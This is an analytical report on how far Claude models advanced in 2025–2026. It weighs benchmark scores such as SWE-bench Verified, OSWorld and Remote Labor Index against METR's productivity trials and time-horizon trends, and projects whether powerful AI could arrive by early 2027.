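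Together, these two groups make up about 160 tasks. Claude gained about 110 tasks between February and November, so better programming could explain the whole gain. That is unlikely, but Epoch AI did not measure how often models use code to complete these tasks. An office that wants a spreadsheet filled in may not care how Claude does it, but the method matters for older business software that can only be operated by hand, and for Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which includes skill with a mouse and keyboard.

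Epoch AI found that about 10% of OSWorld tasks have serious errors. In one, the instruction is to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the grading script also requires pickup and return at noon. In another, the user wants to zoom out of a spreadsheet a little, but the script accepts any smaller size, even one too small to read. Many other instructions are merely vague, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether some were clear enough to follow. A higher score can therefore mean a model has become better at guessing what the task's author meant.

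The human baseline has similar problems. *OSWorld*, the original paper, found that people completed 72.36% of the tasks. But those people were students, some of whom were probably using unfamiliar programs, and they took the test before XLANG Lab made repairs that would probably have raised their scores too. Opus 4.5 scored 66.3%, close to an ordinary person on short tasks, and Sonnet 4.6 matched the baseline three months later. Even then, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4.6 "certainly still lags behind the most skilled humans" at using computers.

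### Newer tests rose as well

If Claude had gained on SWE-bench Verified mainly by memorizing fixes, its scores should have risen more slowly on tests whose answers were harder to find. We can check this with the Opus 4.5 system card, which reports Anthropic's tests of both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on several other benchmarks. These include WebArena, which tests models on working copies of websites, such as an online shop, and MCP Atlas, which tests whether they can find and combine the right software tools for a job.

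| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Failures removed | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.2% | 80.9% | 16% | 0.22 |
| OSWorld | 61.4% | 66.3% | 13% | 0.21 |
| WebArena | 58.5% | 65.3% | 16% | 0.29 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.0% | 57.8% | 16% | 0.31 |
| MCP Atlas | 43.8% | 62.3% | 33% | 0.75 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 13.6% | 37.6% | 28% | 1.34 |

The Terminal-Bench score for Opus 4.5 is the one measured with the same thinking budget as Sonnet 4.5. SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld had the two smallest rises in log-odds, the opposite of what we would expect if the models had memorized answers. The ARC-AGI-2 result is especially hard to attribute to leaked answers because the benchmark's puzzles are private. However, Anthropic later corrected the model's system card to say that it had also trained Opus 4.5 on ARC-AGI-1's public test puzzles, so the model had more practice with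 the format than first reported.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is closer to ordinary programming, and it includes canary strings, which Anthropic's filters look for. Up to 13% of runs were unreliable, mainly because the test computers ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave failing runs more resources for every model it tested. Between Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, Claude's failures fell by 21% on this test and by 25% on SWE-bench Verified, so the two tests broadly agree over the longer period as well.

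SWE-bench Pro allows a similar check, but only for 2026, because Anthropic gave no score for any Claude model before Opus 4.5. OpenAI recommends it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro, it found some contamination, but much less than for SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Opus 4.5 scored 52.0% on SWE-bench Pro, and R&D World lists 69.2% for Opus 4.8. If Anthropic used the same set of problems both times, failures fell by 36%, compared with 40% on SWE-bench Verified.

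So the gains in the second half of 2025 were probably mostly real. The ten-point jump on SWE-bench Verified between February and May, the year's largest, has less support because most of these newer tests have no score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's time horizon grew only from 56 to 86 minutes in those months, which would predict about half the rise in log-odds that SWE-bench showed. Part of the jump may be specific to SWE-bench, due to contamination or training on similar bugs.

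### Where the two benchmarks stand in late 2026

Scores on SWE-bench Verified plateaued only temporarily. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* describes a flattening curve that ends in February 2026 with Opus 4.6 at 81.4%, only half a point above Opus 4.5. By June, Opus 4.8 had scored 88.6%, Claude Fable 5 95.0% and Mythos 5 95.5%. The highest scores are hard to interpret, however, because so many of the last problems have faulty tests.

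The benchmark is now saturated, as the best models' scores are too high and too close together to show which is better. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ by two or three bugs out of 500. Vals AI has archived its SWE-bench page, and Anthropic has moved to other tests for its launches. *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, features the coding test Frontier-Bench, on which the new model more than doubled Opus 4.8's score. That would be impossible on SWE-bench, where Opus 4.8 already scored 88.6%. *Claude Fable 5.2* uses FrontierCode 2.0, on which that model scores 49.1% and its predecessor 32.4%.

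OSWorld is nearly as saturated. In August 2026, Yutori listed Fable 5 at 86.0% and the leading agent at 90.2%, both far above the students' 72%. If about a tenth of the tasks are broken, scores have little room left to rise.

XLANG Lab has built a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, with 108 tasks. According to *OSWorld2.0*, people take a median of about 1.6 hours per task, nearly 50 times as long as for the original tasks. The new benchmark checks many intermediate results, and Epoch AI counts a task as complete only if the agent passes every check.

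## Whether the gains carried over to real work

Outside benchmarks, Claude's gains in 2025 were smaller and much harder to measure. In the first half of the year, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools, which for most of them meant Claude. By the end of the year, such programmers were probably faster with AI, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. Claude Opus 4.5 did acceptable work on fewer than one in 25 freelance projects, which were mostly in fields such as design, video and architecture.

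### Slower with AI, and sure of the opposite

The best-designed study is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real bugs and features to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

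The 246 tasks averaged two hours, and they took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Setting the list of tasks before the coin flip was important because AI can lead people to write more code without getting more work done. Programmers in this trial were slower when they could use AI, but they wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work, so a company that measured productivity in lines of code would have recorded a large gain.

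Screen recordings show that programmers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept. Waiting took only 4% of their time, so a faster model would not have helped much. They also slowed down more on tasks they knew well, where they needed help least.

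Sixteen people is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed by a similar amount, and the others did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. The setting is a bigger limit, because these were experts on mature projects with strict standards. Becker and colleagues think AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

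### A second trial that programmers avoided

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial. With AI, those ten took 18% less time (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

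METR writes the first of these results as "a speedup of -18%", which means 18% faster but is easy to misread as a slowdown. The original group's estimate went from 19% slower to 18% faster, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that the follow-up left it essentially unchanged.

METR doesn't trust these numbers, because by late 2025 many programmers would not agree to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. If that estimate is right, the trial left out tasks on which AI saved 90% of the time. Another programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, so they could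 not say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger, but calls its data "very weak evidence" of how much larger. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speedup of about 6% and gets about 20% with assumptions deliberately chosen to produce a high estimate. A range of 6% to 20% is reasonable given the data, though it can't account for people who never signed up.

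The refusals are also evidence, but weaker than they seem. The programmers in the first trial were also convinced that AI helped them, and they were wrong. Some people may refuse to give up AI because it makes work less tiring. Still, it's hard to mistake a 20-hour job for a two-hour one, so some of the savings these programmers described were probably real.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

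The slowdown in the first trial was surprising partly because the same models could already fix around half the bugs on SWE-bench Verified by themselves. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone on 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. Its code passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and found that none was ready to add to the project. All four that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

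METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair the passing submissions, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the tasks had taken the projects' developers. The average across all 15 submissions was 42 minutes. These figures suggest that Claude's drafts should have saved time, contrary to the trial's result. But METR's reviewers could compare the submissions with the developer's finished version, and a programmer without that version would need longer to find the problems.

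In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what gets merged, from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written fixes for 95 of its problems. The fixes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix. As a control, they reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier and approved only 68% of them. METR corrected for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68%. Even after this correction, about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged, and the models' scores fell by an average of 24 points.

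It is less clear whether the share of fixes that maintainers would merge grew more slowly than benchmark scores. METR's trend lines for the two differ by 9.6 points a year, but most of the difference disappears when only the leading models are included. Maintainers' reasons for rejecting fixes are more informative. Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional fixes were too badly written to accept, so the share that maintainers would merge barely rose. This is another reason to doubt that the ten-point jump on SWE-bench Verified that spring was all useful progress. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality. The benchmark doesn't measure that, so the small rise in scores over those months probably understates how much programmers gained.

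The maintainers also looked at 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a good fix. OpenAI's audit found far more faults, but OpenAI had picked problems that its model often failed.

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a fix after a maintainer objects, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. But every round of feedback takes a maintainer's time, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

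### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic's employees gave a much more favourable account. In August 2025, when Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were its best models, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August. Anthropic (2025) published the results in December. On average, staff reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive because of it. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% gain in productivity.

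More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0% to 20% of their work, though some took this to mean work that needs no checking and others work that needs only a light check. They tended to delegate tasks that were easy to verify, dull or unimportant, and to keep design decisions for themselves. Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires a system that completes long tasks alone, so the delegation figure is a more relevant measure of progress towards it than the productivity figure.

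In the transcripts, the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 in February to 21.2 in August, and human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Better models, better software and more trusting users could all have contributed.

The 50% figure is weak evidence. Staff had to give their names, and they were rating their own employer's product. Enthusiasts were probably more likely to answer. Anthropic's questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, asked staff to recall their AI use a year earlier in bands of 20 percentage points, so the growth over the year is less exact than it looks. The first METR trial also showed that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

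Anthropic also reports a more objective figure, that the number of code changes its engineers merged per person per day rose by 67% when they adopted Claude Code. But more output isn't always more progress. Staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise, including handy tools and small repairs. If Claude assisted with 59% of their output, that extra work made up about 16% of the total. Counting it as worthless would cut the productivity gain from 50% to about 26%. The true gain is presumably between the two, since some of the extra work was exploratory research.

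Figures from other companies are another reason for caution. *Vibe Coding* cites data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers who used AI tools of all kinds. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. METR's Thomas Kwa similarly argues that a large rise in Anthropic's code output in 2026 need not mean an equal rise in research progress.

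Anthropic responded to METR's trial by noting that the conditions in which AI had slowed programmers down, such as large projects and a lot of unwritten knowledge, closely match the work its staff chose not to delegate. Its employees may have learned when to use Claude. This is plausible, but the programmers in METR's trial were also free to work without AI on any task, and did so in about one in six of the recorded tasks. They could not choose well because they did not know when AI helped.

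### Paid freelance projects

All of this evidence is about programming, where Claude is strongest. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for clients on Upwork, including product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

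Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 2.1% of projects, worth $1,280 out of a possible $143,991. The best agent succeeded on 2.5%. Across all the agents, nearly half of the submissions were of poor quality and more than a third were incomplete. In one typical failure, an agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did best at audio editing, simple images, reports and interactive charts.

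The table shows the Claude results that Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists, with the number of projects each percentage implies.

| Model | Success rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.08% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.80% | 38 |

Opus 4.5 completed four more projects than Sonnet 4.5, a difference that could easily be chance. It was also tested with a better scaffold. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) explain that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The organisers fixed both problems before testing Opus 4.5, which still failed more than 96% of the time.

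METR's curve for Opus 4.5 would predict success on about 37% of software tasks that take a person 11.5 hours. The gap between that figure and the index result is so large because the two tests measure different skills. The index favours work that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, and it leaves out back-end programming, one of the things Claude does best. It is therefore weak evidence about software engineering, but good evidence that Claude's progress there had not spread to most other remote work. Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires ability in both software engineering and other remote work.

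The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports the results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer, so length doesn't seem to be why the models fail. They still couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finished some jobs in minutes that take a person hours. A trend in METR's time horizon is therefore a poor basis for predicting when AI will be able to do this kind of work.

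*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) dates those later results to July 2026. Part of the rise again comes from the scaffold. The newer Claude models ran in Claude Code with up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, more than twice as many as people did, so automatic grading overstated the models' performance here, as it had in METR's studies of code.

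### How the results fit together

A simple model of delegation explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a task takes a programmer *h* minutes by hand. Prompting Claude and checking its work takes *c* minutes, and the result is usable with probability *p*. If it isn't, the programmer throws it away and does the task by hand. The expected time with AI is then:

time with AI = *c* + (1 − *p*) · *h*

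This is less than *h* only if *p* · *h* is greater than *c*. With an invented but plausible *c* of 25 minutes, the results are:

| Chance that the result is usable | Task that takes 60 minutes by hand | Task that takes 120 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67 minutes (12% more) | 109 minutes (9% less) |
| 50% | 55 minutes (8% less) | 85 minutes (29% less) |
| 70% | 43 minutes (28% less) | 61 minutes (49% less) |

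Someone who knows a project well works faster by hand, so a weak model slows them down. The same model can help a newcomer who would need twice as long by hand. Strict standards make the result less likely to be usable and slower to check, as METR found when it reviewed Claude's submissions. The programmers in METR's first trial had all of these disadvantages. Anthropic's staff could pick tasks that were quick to check, and by August they had better models and Claude Code.

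Under this model, AI could go from slowing programmers down at the start of 2025 to speeding them up by the end without a sudden leap in ability, because moving from 30% to 50% is enough to turn a loss into a gain on the shorter task.

It doesn't explain why people misjudge their own speed, or why self-reports are so much higher than measurements. Self-reports are higher partly because they often measure something different. Someone who uses Claude to build a chart in one hour instead of ten saves nine hours only if they would have built the chart anyway. METR (2026) raised this problem in an analysis of Claude Code transcripts, and treated the time saved on AI-assisted tasks as a loose upper limit on the productivity gain. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) therefore asked how much more value they produced with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. This is a better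 question, but the answers are still self-reported.

### Was Opus 4.5 a step change?

Many programmers date a sudden improvement to late November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 alongside a major update to Claude Code. They describe going from writing code with Claude's help to assigning it whole tasks and reviewing the results. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham took it as given that programmers had sped up in the previous few months and were spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

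No controlled study has tested this claim. Anthropic's staff study took place three months before Opus 4.5 came out, and the newest model in the maintainer study is Sonnet 4.5. METR's second trial began in August, but its published estimates don't separate the earlier months from the later ones. Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees about Opus 4.5. They reported large gains, but they were a different group from the employees who answered in September.

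The indirect evidence points to a real but less abrupt improvement. Opus 4.5's time horizon was still well above Sonnet 4.5's in METR's reruns, but part of the original jump was probably chance. The longest Claude Code sessions also grew smoothly across model releases, whereas they should have lengthened suddenly if Opus 4.5 had immediately changed how people worked.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from Claude Code. Claude Code seems to have mattered, since Sonnet 4.5 had reproduced considerably more research findings in it than in other scaffolds, and most of the 18 Anthropic employees asked would rather have lost Opus 4.5 than Claude Code. But METR (2026) found no large difference between Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code and in METR's usual scaffold. METR adjusts its scaffold for the models it tests, so Claude Code may greatly improve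 on poor scaffolds but not on good ones.

METR acknowledges that its test is limited because the model worked alone, whereas people usually step in when they use Claude Code. Features that make it easier to correct a mistake or return to an earlier version save a programmer time without helping the model finish more tasks by itself. In the formula above, a better model raises *p*, and better software for working with it lowers *c*. METR's result suggests that the November gain in unaided ability came mainly from the model, but it doesn't show how much of the speedup programmers noticed came from the software. Separating the two effects would require a trial that gave some programmers the old model in the new Claude Code.

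## The pace that powerful AI by early 2027 required

At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of finishing a software task that takes a person about five hours. Anthropic expected AI that outdoes Nobel laureates by early 2027, a little over a year later. At its 2025 pace, Claude's time horizon, the length of task it has an even chance of finishing, would reach a little over two working weeks by then. Even a one-month horizon would meet only part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI, so the forecast depended on much faster progress.

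### Extending the trend to March 2027

Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, and METR's revised estimate of its 50% horizon is 320 minutes. If "early 2027" means 1 March, that leaves 462 days. A horizon that doubles every *D* days would by then have reached:

horizon = 320 minutes × 2^(462 / *D*)

| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon on 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR, leading models since 2019 | 27 hours |
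| 131 days | METR, leading models since 2023 | 61 hours |
| About 122 days | Anthropic's "roughly every four months" | 74 hours |
| 113 days | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 91 hours |
| 89 days | METR, leading models since 2024 | 195 hours |

A working month is about 167 hours, so only the fastest of these rates would reach it by the deadline. Claude's horizon would have had to double every 93 days, compared with every 113 days in 2025. The difference is not large, and the 2025 figure is too uncertain to rule out the faster pace.

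The 89-day rate covers the shortest of METR's three periods, and METR got 109 days for the same period with its original tasks. The projection also depends on the starting point. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which at the 113-day rate gives a range of 48 to 207 hours. METR's later correction to its curves could lower the central estimate from 91 hours to about 50.

These horizons are all for a 50% success rate. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 27 minutes. If that doubled every 113 days, it would reach just under eight hours by March 2027. An employer could then expect Claude to finish a day's work four times out of five, provided the work resembled METR's tasks.

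### Why a month of software work isn't enough

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, made one month its target for two reasons. The researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that could outperform most experts who have a month for a task would necessarily be better than people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly when new employees start to be useful, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn the background a job requires.

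That is further from powerful AI than it sounds, because Ngo had in mind a month of any kind of work and METR, as it notes in a footnote, tested only software and research tasks. The paper's central forecast for a month of software work was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. METR said the date could be early 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, but had little confidence in that trend because it was based on seven models.

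A time horizon mainly measures the third of Amodei's six properties, the ability to complete long tasks alone, and only in one field. It reveals very little about the other five. A good professional can't solve some problems, however long they have, so a long horizon doesn't prove Nobel-level ability. Horizons for visual computer use were far shorter than those for software, and METR's researcher put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR's tasks also involve no teamwork, and the number of copies a company can run depends on its chips.

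In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to estimate how far an AI with a month-long horizon, meaning one that succeeds on 80% of month-long tasks with clear instructions and ready-made tests, is from a superhuman coder that could take over coding at an AI company. A superhuman coder does any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every engineer it employs.

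Eli Lifland's median estimates for the remaining steps, in months of progress at the 2024 rate, were three for handling very large codebases, six for working without ready-made tests, about seven for speed and cost, and nearly nine for everything else, or about two years in total. Nikola Jurkovic's estimates add up to almost a year and a half. Both sets are largely guesses, and the range for a single step can run from weeks to years. These steps lead only to a superhuman coder, which would not need to be able to choose which experiments were worth doing, let alone outdo a Nobel laureate in biology.

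Lifland and Jurkovic also estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder would need on tasks like METR's. Lifland's median was ten years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. An 80-fold disagreement based on the same data is a good reason not to treat any particular horizon as marking the arrival of powerful AI.

### Greenblatt's timetable

Anthropic published almost no intermediate forecasts, so there was no official way to check in 2026 whether progress was on course. Ryan Greenblatt supplied some in a November 2025 essay for Redwood Research. Greenblatt assumed that powerful AI would finish training at the start of March 2027, that progress would be fairly smooth, and that AI would speed up AI research on the way. Greenblatt took the milestones from an existing scenario, "AI 2027", and compressed its timeline to about 60% of its original length.

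| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3× | About half of tasks that take an engineer 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8× | Most tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3× | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5× | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | Virtually all research engineering |
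| February 2027 | – | Virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

These are randomly chosen tasks from the company's own work, which tend to be messier than METR's. Greenblatt guessed that a model's horizon on them is about half its METR horizon. By that estimate, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 2.5 hours on these tasks when it came out three weeks later. A steady climb from 1.5 hours in October to a full day in March would have reached about that length in late November, so Claude was on schedule at the end of 2025.

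Staying on the timetable would be hard because the internal horizon would have to grow from one working day to ten between March and June 2026, which is more than three doublings in three months. Replying to a reader of the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt said this required a doubling time of less than a month, while he expected one of about five and a half months. The reader had argued for three and a half months, partly because unreleased models from OpenAI and Google had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Even the reader's faster rate would lead to a horizon of only about three days in December 2026, when the timetable needed AI to do nearly all research engineering, so neither rate came near meeting Anthropic's date.

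Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and expected AI progress in December 2026 to be roughly where the timetable placed it in March 2026, with research engineers working about 1.75 times as fast and AI typically completing tasks nearly a day long. If AI met the June 2026 milestones on time, Greenblatt would have raised the probability only to about 15%.

Such caution is partly because automating engineering and reaching powerful AI are different achievements. METR compares AI with good engineers, while full automation means beating the best engineers at the hardest tasks. Greenblatt noted that AI often takes more than a year to get from the first level to the second. Some tasks would probably also need awkward skills that most tasks don't. Once engineering was fully automated, Greenblatt thought AI might take another one to four years to be able to do nearly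 everything else.

Another reader of the essay reached a similar figure with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that a pattern will continue from how long it has lasted. Under this rule, a trend that has held for six years has a 7/9 chance of holding for two more, so the chance of a break is 22%. If half of all breaks are upward, the chance of faster growth is 11%, and only some of that growth would be fast enough for powerful AI. The rule uses no information about AI beyond the length of the trend, so it is best treated as a check that 6% is not absurdly low.

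Greenblatt took seriously the counterargument that a trend in time horizons might be a poor guide to progress in agentic coding, because AI could barely do it eighteen months earlier. For that reason, Greenblatt gave a 15% chance that AI would be making engineers at AI companies more than ten times as productive by the end of 2026. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that Greenblatt's probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 had risen from about 15% to just under 30%.

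### Slower than "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading company early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. Greenblatt placed the scenario's equivalent of powerful AI in September 2027, six months after Anthropic's date. Anthropic's forecast therefore required faster progress than a scenario many readers already considered extreme.

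One of the scenario's two benchmark forecasts for mid-2025 was 85% on SWE-bench Verified. The best actual score at that point was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, and Opus 4.5 reached only 80.9% in November. Other forecasters were also too optimistic. The median forecast for the end of the year was 88% in an AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the shortfall, since OpenAI later found that many of the problems had unfair tests.

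The other forecast was 65% on OSWorld, which *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) quotes from a footnote. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% at the end of September, and *Checking in on AI-2027* called the forecast remarkably accurate, with the score a month late and three points short. That assessment is too generous, because the forecast was made before XLANG Lab repaired the benchmark, and the repairs raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by almost eight points. If they helped later models as much, no Claude model reached the equivalent of 65% in 2025.

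AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Averaged over categories of prediction, progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. The mean of the individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%, but seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, which the project considered less informative than abilities. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, while AI's speedup of research was behind it.

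In the scenario, its version of powerful AI arrives 29 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, progress in the last nine months of 2025 covered about six of those months. To meet Anthropic's date of March 2027, the remaining 23 months of progress would have to happen in the 14 months from January 2026, which is about two and a half times as fast as in 2025. If progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, powerful AI would arrive around December 2028, and at 84%, around February 2028.

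A more favourable result was that METR's 80% horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. (The figure was 0.66 on the graph first published, which contained an error.) But growth in these runs speeds up sharply later on, so the pace was easier to match in 2025 than it will be afterwards. In the same run, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Getting there from Opus 4.5's 27 minutes would take eight doublings in thirteen months, or one every 50 days.

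The authors' expectations had also moved later over 2025. By early 2026, they calculated that the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030, allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, if the rest of the scenario held at its 2025 pace. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved forecasts earlier again, and Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

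### Could AI speed up its own development in time?

All these projections assume that progress continues at roughly its past rate. Amodei's best argument against them is that AI was starting to do the work of improving AI. In February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that coding models were speeding up overall progress by perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. He expected the effect to keep snowballing.

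Suppose that it did, and that the gain tripled every six months, from 15% in February 2026 to 45% in August and 135% in February 2027. If Claude's horizon would otherwise double every 113 days, and faster research shortens that time in proportion, the horizon on 1 March 2027 would be about 375 hours instead of 91. Such a large difference from a modest initial gain shows why people inside AI companies took the feedback loop seriously. But even 375 hours is only a little over two working months, at 50% reliability.

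A gain that keeps tripling is optimistic, because writing code is only part of AI research. Amodei referred to Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design for what happens when part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

Here *f* is the share of total time that the sped-up part originally took, and *s* is how many times faster it becomes. Redwood Research's essay estimates that making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster, which corresponds to an *f* of about 0.46. With the same *f*, doubling engineers' speed makes progress 30% faster, and even instant engineering makes it only 85% faster. To go beyond that, AI has to take over the rest of the job, including deciding what to try.

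Much of the rest is waiting for experiments. A researcher has to test an idea for a better training method on a cluster of chips, and writing the code in an hour instead of a day doesn't shorten the test. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that a 50% rise in researchers' productivity might speed up the discovery of better algorithms by only 15%, because limited computing power would hold it back. The AI Futures Project applied the same reasoning to Anthropic's November survey, in which staff reported a median doubling of output from Opus 4.5, and concluded that research as a whole was speeding up by much less.

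AI could plausibly get around some of this by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones, but that relies on research judgment, which Anthropic's own staff still found lacking in Opus 4.5.

Diminishing returns are a further obstacle. Researchers try the most promising ideas first, so each later improvement tends to take more work, and AI labour has to keep growing just to maintain the old pace. The AI Futures Project also expected growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow. It estimated, though it was very unsure, that no leading company had done a training run much larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. If both kinds of growth slow, some of the gain from AI researchers would only make up for progress that had previously come from adding chips and staff.

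Patel raised a different objection. If a better coding model helps its owner build the next one, the leading company should pull away, yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept overtaking each other. The AI Futures Project had expected a lead of three to nine months but found a lead of zero to two months. Amodei replied to Patel that a 5% speed-up had been too small to notice and that rivals also used Anthropic's models to write code. Both points are plausible, but they also mean that 2025 provided almost no direct evidence for the feedback loop, because it had barely started.

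### Could the trend bend upward by itself?

Horizons might also grow faster without help from AI researchers. For a person, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks, because someone who can plan a month's work already has most of the skills for a longer project. If the same is true of AI, each doubling should be easier than the last. METR makes the related point that an AI as general as a person would have no upper limit on its horizon.

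Lifland and Jurkovic gave faster-than-exponential growth a probability of 40% to 45% and modelled it by making each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the time horizon starts at 320 minutes and the first doubling takes 113 days, five doublings take about 463 days, and the horizon reaches 171 hours almost exactly on 1 March 2027. Moderate acceleration would therefore have been enough for a month-long horizon, though not for powerful AI.

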